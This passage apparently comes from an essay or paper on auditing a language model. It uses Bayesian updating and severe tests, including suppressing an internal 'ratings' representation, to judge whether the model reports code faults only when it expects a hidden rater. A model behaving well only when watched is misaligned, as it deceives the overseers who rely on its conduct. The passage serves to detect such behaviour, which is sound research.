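For the last test, researchers need to find a pattern that appears when ratings come up in a conversation and that makes the model talk about ratings when they amplify it. These two requirements apply the information and use principles again.

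Suppose the auditor first gives Readings A, B, C and D probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. The model reports the fault when nobody will rate it and reports nothing when the code is sound. To update, the auditor multiplies each reading's starting probability by the chance of each result under that reading, then rescales the four numbers to add up to 100%. This assumes that a slip in one test doesn't make a slip in another more likely. Reading A is now at about 85%, C at 13%, B at 2% and D below 0.1%.

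Friedman and Duede, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call a test severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. The model has passed a test that is severe for Reading B, since a model that fits Reading B would almost certainly have kept quiet when nobody was going to rate it. But the test doesn't help to decide between Readings A and C, because a model that fits Reading C would also have reported the fault. Reading A is therefore still between six and seven times as probable as Reading C.

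Suppressing the model's representation of ratings distinguishes Reading A from Reading C. If the model still reports the fault, the probability of Reading A rises to about 99% and that of Reading C falls below 1%. If the model does not report it, Reading C rises to about 66% and Reading A falls to 23%.

If researchers can't find a pattern to suppress, readings A and C remain tied, and the auditor can fall back on Lewis's presumption that nobody is certain of a hidden rater before seeing any evidence. To detect a model that merely suspects a hidden rater, the auditor should also increase what the model loses by reporting.

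The list may also leave out the correct reading. One sign of this would be a result that is unlikely under every listed reading, such as a model reporting faults in Python but never in Java. The auditor would then have to look for new readings instead of choosing the best one on the list.

If the model stops reporting faults after the suppression, that does not prove it cared about ratings either, since interfering with a network can make it worse at its job. Researchers can check for this by suppressing an unrelated pattern equally strongly. If the model stops reporting faults then too, the interference has probably damaged its ability to find them.
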